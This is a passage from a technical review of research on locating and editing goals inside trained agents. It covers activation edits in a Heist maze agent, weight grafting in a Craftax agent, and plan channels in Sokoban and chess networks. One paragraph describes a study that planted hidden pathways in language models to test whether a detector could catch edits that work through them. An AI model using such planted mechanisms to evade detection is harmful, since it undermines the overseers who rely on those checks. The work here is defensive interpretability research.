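If activation levels encode the target, shifting them should change the target. To test this, the researchers added a constant to every activation in a layer, ran the agent in the cross maze, and repeated this for a range of constants.

| Layer | Constant added | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 (no edit) | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
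| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem, 50% |

This simple edit worked much better than the other methods tested, including the kind of steering vectors that had worked on the mouse. When the constant was extreme, the agent more often failed to collect any object, but it generally still found its way to one.

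The green-key result is better evidence of a change of target than anything from the mouse experiments. An edit that only pushed the agent in one direction would not have produced it, because the green key's position varied between trials. The constant is also the same at every square of the grid, so the network had to supply the key's location itself, and the agent reached the key 94 per cent of the time. In this maze, at least, the researchers could change which kind of object the agent sought and it could still navigate.

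The control is crude, however. The researchers admit that it is hard to predict which constant will produce which target. A negative constant gave the red key in conv4a and a positive one gave it in conv2a, so increasing the constant does not step through the targets in a fixed order. The figures are also the highest results from a sweep over many values, which tends to make a method look better than it is. All four objects were familiar from training, so the experiment did not test whether the network could accept a new kind of target.

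### Marking places still to visit

To find out why activation levels matter, the researchers tracked the channel averages through whole episodes. The averages jumped each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, the average began at −12.6 and ended at −0.8. A map of the channel showed strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze the agent had not yet visited. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose to near zero.

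This suggests an explanation for the green-key result. Activations are most negative at the start of a level, when nothing has been collected. Adding a positive constant makes them resemble those from a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. But by the same reasoning, a negative constant should keep the agent heading for the blue key, and in conv4a it sent the agent to the red one. The researchers suggest that the signal might somehow wrap around, but they are unsure.

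They tested the role of the negative regions by clamping the activations there to zero. When they clamped three arms of the cross maze, the agent went to the fourth in every trial, although the other three were open. They then removed channels from the edit as long as it still worked every time, and found that 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough. Leaving out a single important channel could lower the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

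The paper describes the negative activations both as suppressing future objectives and as marking places worth visiting. The clamping results favour the second description. If negative values suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent into the clamped arms, but it stayed away.

Clamping shows that the agent can be steered away from a place, but not that it can be made to ignore a kind of target. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever they contained. An edit that stopped it from pursuing blue keys would have made it ignore the blue key in any arm. To send the agent to the green key by clamping, an experimenter has to find the key first and then clamp everywhere else. Clamping may hide part of the maze from the later layers, much as subtracting the cheese vector seemed to give the mouse a blind spot. An agent that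 walked to whatever object it could detect would respond to clamping in the same way, even without a mechanism for choosing between targets.

*Understanding RL Vision* compared this kind of edit with a real change to the game, as Mini and colleagues did when they moved the cheese. The researchers edited the weights of their CoinRun network to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, and the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent. When they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20 per cent, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. The cross maze is too easy to reveal such a gap, because clamping works every time there.

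### Edits outside the normal range

In another experiment, the researchers set one channel to a chosen value at a single location and recorded which object the agent pursued. Different ranges of values made it pursue different objects, which appears to confirm that activation level encodes the target, although most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activity. The researchers accept that such edits exploit structure in the weights without reproducing how the network normally works.

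Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, a small network sorts inputs of four numbers into class A and class B. One of its units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four inputs.

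Suppose an experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network then answers "A", but only because of a unit that outputs 0 for every genuine A, so we can't infer from this result how the network normally recognises an A.

Some unusual activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. But Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can have the intended effect in one context and a different effect in another. Someone who only wants to redirect an agent may not mind if the edit works through an unnatural route, but they have less reason to expect it to work in situations they have not tried.

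The Heist researchers acknowledge that adding a constant to a layer has this weakness too. The +4.8 that produced the green key is less than half the 11.8 rise in channel 18's average during an episode, but the game is unlikely ever to shift every activation in the layer by the same amount. Clamping to zero is better evidence because zero is a normal value that the network itself produces in areas the agent has cleared.

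An edit can still work through an abnormal mechanism when every unit's value is normal. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and tested whether a detector could identify the edits that succeeded through them. The detector was least reliable when every unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits showed signs of depending on abnormally active units, so the problem may be uncommon. But this check could miss unusual combinations, and a small game-playing network may differ from a language model.

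### Target first, direction later?

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to read the current target and the direction of movement. They interpret the results as showing that the convolutional layers first identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then compute how to get there.

| Probe accuracy (%) | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
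| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The first half of this account fits the figures better than the second. Probe accuracy for the target is high early on and then falls, from 99.3 per cent in conv3a to 76.8 per cent in fc2. Accuracy for direction rises by only 3.7 percentage points between the same two layers, with a dip along the way. Most of its improvement comes before conv4a, in the supposed target stage. In fc2, part of the supposed navigation stage, accuracy is still higher for the target than for direction. Both kinds of information are present through most of the network, and only the balance between them changes.

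Both probes perform at about chance in fc3 (the last column), where the network is forming its final action probabilities. The agent still moves competently, so the network can hardly have lost the direction by then, and the probe probably failed to detect it.

High target accuracy may have a simpler explanation. The agent nearly always takes the keys in the same order, so the current target is usually the first key on the list that is still in the maze. A probe could therefore score well by detecting which keys remain, even if the network stored no target. Running the probe while a constant steers the agent to the green key could distinguish these explanations. If the probe's output changed to green with the blue key still in view, the probe would be tracking the agent's target. It would probably be detecting the remaining keys if its output stayed blue.

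## A survival-game agent redirected through its weights but not its activations

The mouse and the Heist agent had few targets to choose from. In *Searching for Goals* (2025), Thomas Bush tried to retarget a more versatile agent. Bush also described the project in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which the player must survive, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Bush first tried editing the agent's activations, which failed to redirect it, and then succeeded for a range of tasks by editing its weights.

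### A game that seems to call for planning

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed the game *Craftax* to test exploration, memory and long-term planning. It has nine floors with randomly generated layouts, and the player sees only the area nearby. The game has 65 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or killing a zombie. Completing one for the first time in an episode earns a reward of 1, 3, 5 or 8, depending on its difficulty.

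Bush had three reasons to expect reusable planning in such a game. The game has no single end goal. Many tasks have prerequisites, so an agent pursuing a pickaxe must first pursue wood and a crafting table. The same abilities, such as navigation and combat, also serve many tasks. An agent built like corridor agent B, with one slot for its current target and shared skills for reaching it, would be well suited to the game.

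An agent does not have to work that way, however. The game rewards both the first piece of wood and the pickaxe, so an agent can learn much of the sequence one reward at a time. The standard agents that Matthews and colleagues tested mastered most of the basic achievements and made no progress on the hardest ones.

Bush's agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for 1 billion steps. It had a memory of past observations, which it processed together with the current one. Each observation was a long list of numbers describing the agent's surroundings, inventory and health. Bush followed the design in *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, an implementation that had beaten the standard agents and reached the game's third level.

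### Probes that did no better than the raw observation

If the agent kept its current target in its activations, an experimenter might be able to read the target and overwrite it. Bush trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of activations, to predict four things that might reveal a target: the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were linear probes trained on the raw observation, before the network had processed it.

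A probe could predict the agent's next target from the network's activations even if the network stored no target, because the activations also carry information about the agent's inventory and surroundings. For example, an agent standing beside a crafting table with wood and no pickaxe will probably make a pickaxe next. The second set of probes, the raw-observation baseline, measures how much of the first set's accuracy could come from this information. Without this baseline, the first set would have looked like good evidence that the network stores its goals.

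Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this reasoning into a formula. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The probe's result is then

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied the formula to published probes, including one on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. A move in Othello can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A predictor that ignored these flips and used only who had placed each disc scored 0.80, which is the floor. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board, so *U* = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3. The probe's accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network tracked flips. A different probe, which labelled discs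 as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which was good evidence that the network tracked them.

The Craftax probes did no better than their baseline. Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly, which is somewhat stronger than the comparison allows. A probe has little room to improve on a baseline that is already high. Garg makes this point about probes for a chatbot user's age, gender and other attributes. The conversation text alone gave accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, so high probe scores could neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user.

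Two probes can also reach the same accuracy by getting different cases right. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a more sensitive comparison, in which one probe gets only the baseline information and another gets both the baseline and the activations. Any improvement must come from something the activations add. This could matter in Craftax because the agent has a memory, so its activations might encode iron that it passed earlier and that is no longer in the current observation.

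Bush also used the probes' learned directions as steering vectors, and the agent did not pursue other goals. This counts against the simplest form of retargeting, but it too can be explained without ruling retargeting out. A probe for "will craft a pickaxe next" may have learned to detect wood and a nearby table. Adding its vector would then give the agent false information about its situation without changing any stored target.

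### Grafting weights from a retrained agent

The second attempt borrowed a method from research on language models. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, wanted to know where a model stores a skill that it acquires through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. They copied some of the fine-tuned model's weights into the original model, a procedure they call grafting:

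grafted weights = *γ* × fine-tuned weights + (1 − *γ*) × original weights.

The mask *γ* is 1 for each weight copied from the fine-tuned model and 0 for each weight left at its original value. If the original weights are (2, 5, 1), the fine-tuned weights are (2.1, 5, 3) and the mask is (0, 0, 1), the grafted weights are (2, 5, 3). In RoBERTa, a language model with about 100 million parameters, grafting 0.01 per cent of the weights recovered at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a range of language tasks.

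Bush fine-tuned the Craftax agent for 50 million steps on each of a dozen new rewards, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. Each reward was given for only one kind of action.

| The agent earned reward only for | What the task requires |
|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Making torches or arrows | Wood, plus coal or stone, at a crafting table |
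| Gathering wood, stone, coal or iron | Nothing for wood; a pickaxe for the others |
| Placing stone on water or on lava | Stone, and a route to the water or lava |

Bush then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured its average reward over 1,000 episodes. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5,000,000 weights made the original agent perform as well as the fully fine-tuned one. With 50,000 weights copied, it hunted cows, made torches or placed stone on water, depending on which fine-tuned agent the weights came from.

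These scores show that the agent stayed competent enough to do the new task. They are weaker evidence that the agent was fully redirected, because they measure only the new reward. An agent could score well by killing many cows while still collecting its old achievements whenever no cow was near.

The small number of weights is also partly due to the method. A penalty on the absolute size of each change pushes small changes toward zero as strongly as large ones, so changes that contribute little shrink to zero. Panigrahi and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a common training algorithm, no small graft worked well unless they had added such a penalty. The penalty may therefore have concentrated in a few weights a change that ordinary training would have spread over many.

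In another respect, Bush's method was less favourable to small grafts, yet it still needed few weights. It selected the weights that had changed most, which Panigrahi and colleagues had found worked much worse than searching for a good mask, especially when the graft was very small.

### Overlap between goals and between seeds

If the copied weights relate to particular goals, similar goals should share some of them. Bush compared the 25,000 most-changed weights for each pair of rewards and found that the overlap made intuitive sense. For instance, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons shared many weights. Bush attributes this to both tasks needing similar abilities, including exploration, survival and combat. If that is right, the weights encode skills as well as goals, because needing similar abilities would not produce overlap in weights that encoded only what to hunt.

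Bush also repeated the fine-tuning for each reward with five random seeds, so that the agent trained in different worlds. A substantial share of the most-changed weights appeared in all five runs. The expected overlap by chance would be about 0.00002 weights (5,000,000 × 0.005⁵). Bush takes the overlap as evidence that at least some of these weights correspond to the task.

Overlap above chance is weak evidence here, because the same weights might change whatever the agent is learning. This seems to happen when language models are trained by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared two runs that differed in seed, data and training algorithm. Of the weights that changed in one run, 59.1 per cent also changed in the other, against 23.0 per cent expected by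 chance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, likewise found that which weights change depends mainly on the model before fine-tuning and hardly on the data. When they transformed the model's weights in a way that preserved its behaviour, the overlap disappeared.

The overlap between seeds is ambiguous because certain weights may tend to change whatever the goal, although a small game-playing agent may differ from a language model in this respect. The pattern across goals is better evidence. A general tendency for certain weights to change would raise the overlap between every pair of goals, but it would not by itself make the weight changes for zombies resemble those for skeletons more than those for other targets.

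### Two goals at once

Bush next grafted the weights for two goals into the agent together, averaging any weight that both sets included. In most cases the agent pursued both goals.

This is evidence against the Craftax agent having a single goal slot like corridor agent B's. Averaging that slot's values for cell 5 and cell 1 would send agent B to cell 3, which is neither goal. The Craftax agent behaved more as though different goals had their own weights, which an experimenter could strengthen separately.

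Panigrahi and colleagues had found something similar in a language model trained on eight tasks at once. Grafting the weights for several of those tasks kept around 70 per cent of the improvement on them and on related tasks, without helping much on the rest. But when Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, merged two language models trained separately on mathematics through reinforcement learning, every standard merging method produced a model that performed worse than the average of the two. Bush's penalty and small grafts may have kept the goals from interfering with each other, so the Craftax result gives little reason to expect goals in larger models to combine as easily.

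### A goal evaluator or a set of reflexes

Bush considers two explanations for how the grafts work. The weights may evaluate how attractive each action is for different goals, in which case grafting makes one goal count for more. Or they may produce reflexes, such as attacking a cow when one is nearby, in which case grafting strengthens some of them. The second explanation resembles shard theory, which describes an agent's values as many influences that particular situations activate.

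Bush calls the weight experiments inconclusive but thinks the agent more likely relies on reflexes than on long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. The failure to find goals in the activations fits this view, and so does the apparent lack of a common set of goal weights. The two-goal grafts fit either explanation, because a graft could also raise two entries at once in an evaluator with a separate entry for each goal. Training by reward does not rule out planning, since Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, had already found planning in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

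Success at the longer tasks also fits both explanations. Gathering iron takes several steps, so the agent may be planning toward it. But the original agent had already learned to make pickaxes, which the game rewards, so it may have lacked only a stronger habit of mining iron on sight. A better test would give the agent a goal that requires a familiar skill at an unfamiliar point in the sequence. An agent that could plan toward the new goal should use the skill there, while one that only had stronger habits probably would not.

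### What a small edit can establish

The grafts may not show that the agent's goal is located in those 500 or 50,000 weights, because editing other weights might have worked as well. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a language model in which probes had picked out 16 of 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) as the apparent location of truthfulness. When they optimised an edit to those 16 heads, the model became about as truthful as it did after fine-tuning without that restriction. But optimised edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, and so did edits to a single head for five of the 24 heads they chose at random. Similarly, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that one method for rewriting a stored fact succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at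 every layer of a language model except the last.

Bush's edits also came from optimisation, so other small sets of weights might have redirected the agent equally well. An experimenter could check by choosing 500 weights at random, fine-tuning only those and comparing the results. If the random set worked as well, there would be no more reason to locate the goal in the original set than in the random one.

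Even a unique set of weights would not be a general goal slot. An experimenter can write a new target into agent B's slot without further training, but each new goal in Craftax needed its own 50 million steps of fine-tuning, and the training, not the experimenter, determined which changes were made. This is closer to having an algorithm rewrite agent A's instructions.

The goals were not very new to the agent, either. In ordinary play, the agent already earned a reward the first time it performed most of these acts, and placing stone on water or lava helps it get around. Bush acknowledges that it is unclear how to use the method for arbitrary goals, but suggests that this may matter less for agents based on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal people would want to give them. Even so, someone would have to fine-tune such a model on the new goal to find out which weights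 to copy, and the fine-tuned model would already be pursuing that goal.

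## Planning routes for boxes in Sokoban

Grafted weights gave the Craftax agent new goals, but there was little sign that it planned. In the puzzle game Sokoban, by contrast, researchers have traced how a network plans, in places down to its weights, but the game offers few ways to change what the network plans for.

A Sokoban level shows a small warehouse from above. In the version most of this research uses, four boxes and four target squares lie among walls in an 8 × 8 area, and the agent must get a box onto every target square. It pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there. Because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, the agent benefits from planning its pushes.

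### A network with no built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network could learn to plan without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game's rules. The network is convolutional, like the mouse's, but also recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next. The version that later studies examined has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, and each pass is called a tick. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target square, a penalty of 1 for pushing a box off a target, and a small penalty for every step.

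After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its performance on harder levels improved by about 5 per cent. The image did not change during those steps, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation.

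The agent also seems to give itself time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters. Their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first few steps of a level, even though this lowered its reward. Giving the agent six steps of thinking time first removed about 75 per cent of these early circles, which suggests that most of them delay a push until the plan is ready.

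### Reading the plan and redrawing it

Guez and colleagues judged planning only by behaviour, while Bush and colleagues looked for it inside a network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that no box would leave it again. A second probe predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw observation, whereas the Craftax probes had shown no advantage in that comparison.

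When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to particular target squares. The routes formed over several ticks, often several at once, with some growing forward from boxes and others backward from target squares until they met. Computer scientists call this pattern bidirectional search.

The examples of growing routes come from handmade levels, but Bush and colleagues also ran a separate quantitative test. They built levels in which the obvious first push sealed off a corridor that had another box and target square at its far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. This makes sense if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

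To find out whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers edited them. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "the agent will never step here" to every square of the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same for a box with a short and a long route to a target square. An edit counted as a success only if it sent the agent or box the long way and the agent still solved the level.

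At the last layer, the edits succeeded in 98.8 per cent of cases for the agent's path and 80.6 per cent for the box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. The edits marked only the first square of the long route, and the network filled in much of the rest.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar edit on hard standard levels. Changing a box's predicted direction had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked. Much of the difference arose because edits tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box.

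### How a path grows

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state (the activations it carries forward) without using probes. They found that many channels store the plan directly. In a "box right" channel, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Of these "path channels", 20 store box pushes, 10 store the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Some store moves due within about ten steps and others store later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

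The researchers checked this classification by erasing the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

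The network extends paths using its kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activation from the previous activations of that square and its neighbours. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the kernels for a "box right" channel match this by passing activation from each square to the one on its right, where the box would need its next push. Other kernels pass activation the opposite way, from a square to the one the box would have come from. Taufeeque and colleagues call both kinds plan-extension kernels. They encode part of the game's rules, which nobody gave to the network.

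A row of seven squares shows how this works. There is a box on square 1 and a target square at 7, and the agent stands to the left of the box. The finished path needs a 1 on squares 1 to 6, because the agent must push right from each of them, and a 0 on square 7, where the box should stop. The network starts the path at both ends, with a 1 on the box's square and a 1 on the square just before the target. In a simplified version of the kernels, the new value at square *i* is

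new(*i*) = min(1, old(*i* − 1) + old(*i*) + old(*i* + 1)).

The old(*i* − 1) term extends the path forward from the box, and the old(*i* + 1) term extends it backward from the target square.

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

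The two halves meet after two updates, whereas growing forward from the box alone would take five. The formula alone would also put a 1 on square 7 and on the agent's square, but in the real network, negative signals cancel this overshoot at both ends. The real kernels also have fractional weights, and the network spreads the computation across several channels and layers, so a path can grow by several squares per step. Weaker kernels link channels for different directions, so a path can turn a corner but tends to continue straight.

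The same kernels also remove paths that fail. Walls produce strongly negative activations, and when a path runs into one, the negative value spreads back along the path and erases it, so an alternative can take over. The researchers tested this by making the negative values positive where part of a path was being erased. The neighbouring part of the path then survived 85.1 per cent of the time in the channels for later moves and 48.9 per cent of the time in the channels for imminent moves, perhaps because negative values also have other uses in the latter.

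Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the arrangement is not specific to one training run. It may still depend on the architecture, because a recurrent convolutional network is well suited to spreading activation across a grid.

### Choosing between routes

Sometimes two routes are equally good, such as going down then right or right then down. The "down" and "right" channels then have similar activations at the box's square. Each suppresses the other, so soon only the slightly stronger one remains active. Removing the connections between these two channels left both routes active.

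The network usually picks the shorter route, and Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it does so by storing each route's length. They used a level with a route of length 13 on the left and one of length 7 on the right. They wrote most of both routes into the starting activations and left a gap of two squares in each. The network chose the longer route, because that route reached the target square with a stronger activation. When they left a gap of three squares in the left route and two in the right, the network chose the shorter route.

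The network therefore seems to favour whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. Training penalised the agent for every step, but the path channels do not keep a running total of that penalty. An experimenter who wanted the network to prefer long routes would have no stored total to reverse, so they would have to change how quickly paths grow, and the network relies on that same growth to find paths at all.

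The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues disagree about how far the network evaluates its plans. In 2024, they could not find a representation of each plan's value and tentatively concluded that the network does not compare plans by predicted value. In 2025, they argued that the path activations work somewhat like action values, the numbers that corridor agent C stored for each move. Target squares produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and the network picks the direction with the strongest activation. These findings are compatible if the network compares directions one square at a time, because a probe for the value of a whole plan would then have little to detect.

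The later study also describes the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Its account of the planning process supports this description quite well. This does not mean that the goal is located in a separate part of the network, because the preference for short routes exists only in the way paths grow.

### Which box goes to which target square

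In a level with four boxes and four target squares, a plan has to assign each box to a target. This assignment is the closest thing in Sokoban to target selection, and the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe has no separate step for it. The path channels store a direction at each square and do not label boxes or target squares. An observer can read the assignment by following these directions from a box to the end of its route, but it seems to result from which growing paths happen to meet.

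Bush and colleagues give examples of the assignment of boxes to targets changing as the plan develops. In one level, the network's early plan sent two boxes to the leftmost target square. One of them could not reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the plan sent the other box to a target at the top instead. The change appeared in the same square-by-square predictions as the routes.

Competition between directions may not fully explain this. It happens only between directions at the same square, but two boxes can approach a target square from different sides without their routes sharing any square from which the agent would push. The network may have another way of detecting conflicts. Bush and colleagues found a hint of one when they edited the plan in levels where an early push would block a corridor. When they made the network represent that the agent would enter the corridor, the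 agent often pushed the box out of the way instead. This edit worked well at the second layer and much less well at the third, which suggests to them that the network checks for conflicts at about that point. But the edit tested a conflict between the agent's path and a push, so it is only indirect evidence about how the network matches boxes to target squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked more directly for a stored choice of target, using a probe for the next target square. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 54.3 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent for the box-direction probe. Edits based on it changed the agent's actions as intended only 4.6 per cent of the time. A probe for the next box scored better, at 74.2 per cent, but edits based on it worked only 5.5 per cent of the time. These results make it unlikely that the network has an easily edited slot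 like corridor agent B's, though it could still store the choice in a form that a linear probe would miss.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues say their account also does not cover how or when the network switches between boxes. The network could therefore still have a separate mechanism for choosing which box to push, although it would determine only the order in which the boxes are moved, not the agent's goal.

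### Editing a plan is not editing a goal

Satellite navigation illustrates the difference between changing a route and changing a destination. If a driver drags the suggested route onto another road, the software still guides the car to the original address, and it finds another way there if the new road is closed. If the driver enters a new address, the software plans every later route to that address.

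The successful Sokoban edits are of the first kind. They made an agent or a box take a longer route, but the boxes still ended up on target squares. When the researchers stopped holding an inferior plan in place, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. When Bush and colleagues blocked a planned route by adding a wall partway through a level, the network planned a new route between the same box and target square. The process that produces plans was still working toward the original objective.

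This suggests a way to test whether an edit has changed the network's goal. An experimenter would make the edit, block the agent's route to the new goal, and see whether the network found another route without further help. If the experimenter had to edit in the second route too, the first edit would have changed only the plan.

*Searching for Goals* states that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. It does not give a reason, but one may be that every training level had the same objective, which was to put a box on every target square. The network needed activations to represent the positions of the boxes and target squares, because these changed from level to level. But training could build the fixed objective into the weights, so the network did not need an activation to distinguish that objective from others.

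Probing and activation patching both need runs in which the agent pursued different objectives, but an ordinary Sokoban agent provides no such runs.

Controlling which box goes to which target would not help much, because the boxes are identical and every target needs one. Swapping two boxes' destinations leaves the finished puzzle looking the same. An experimenter might instead write a false target into the channels that mark the real ones. If the network then pushed a box there, the edit would have changed its belief about the level, not its objective, as with the mouse and the false cheese.

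### What another objective could reuse

Suppose someone wanted the agent to push boxes onto a new kind of floor tile and ignore the old target squares. The plan-extension kernels would still be correct, because a push to the right moves a box one square to the right whatever the goal is. But they would still be biased toward short, straight routes.

One experiment shows that changing these kernels can improve the network's planning without altering its objective. The network was trained on 10 × 10 levels and fails on long zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15, because activation fades as a path gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25. This is the converse of retargeting, which would change the objective and leave the planning ability intact.

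The path store could also stay, because a path channel can hold any route across the grid. The channels that turn the stored plan into the agent's next move could stay too.

Only part of the evaluation would be reusable. The negative signals at walls would still be correct, because walls block boxes under any objective. The competition that selects the strongest direction would also still work. But the positive signals come from target squares. Kernels near the input respond to the colour of those squares and start paths beside them, and other signals make paths stop there. The weights behind these signals are the closest thing anyone has found to the network's objective, and an experimenter would have to change them to make paths lead to the new tiles.

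Editing the input kernels might not be enough, because traces of the old objective could remain elsewhere in the network. Whether a push is a mistake depends on the objective, since a corner is a trap for a box unless it contains a target square. The network avoids many such traps, and some of the weights responsible may still favor pushes onto the old target squares and discourage pushes onto the new tiles. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and some of the network's choices between plans depend on seemingly irrelevant details of the level.

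The network's planning machinery is reusable for objectives that amount to moving boxes to marked places, but much less so for objectives that need more than new endpoints. If the aim were to keep all the boxes away from one another, for example, no fixed square would mark the end of a route, so the backward half of the search would have nowhere to start.

Researchers could investigate this by training the same kind of network on a game whose objective varies. Guez and colleagues also used MiniPacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man, and one implementation offers five reward schemes. Training a network on all five, with a signal showing which one applies, would encourage it to represent its objective separately from its knowledge of how to move.

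## Chess networks that look ahead toward a single goal

Chess, like Sokoban, gives a network one objective that never changes during training. Unlike Sokoban, it has an opponent, so a player must anticipate the reply to judge a move. Most research on planning in chess networks has studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search that explores possible sequences of moves.

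*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the network and the search work together. The network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. The search spends more time on moves that have a high probability or lead to positions with a good predicted result, and the engine plays the move the search visited most. In training, the policy head learns to match those visit counts, and the value head learns to match the final result.

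The full engine looks ahead with a tree search that its programmers built in. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed this search to test whether the network also looks ahead by itself, in the single pass it makes through its layers for each position.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so every square has its own residual stream. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The network plays well even without the tree search. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

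### A knight sacrifice

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, which opens the h-file, the column where Black's king stands. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Giving away the knight looks like a blunder to a player who doesn't consider that third move.

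The researchers wanted puzzles that simple rules of thumb could not solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those in which a small network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, while Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

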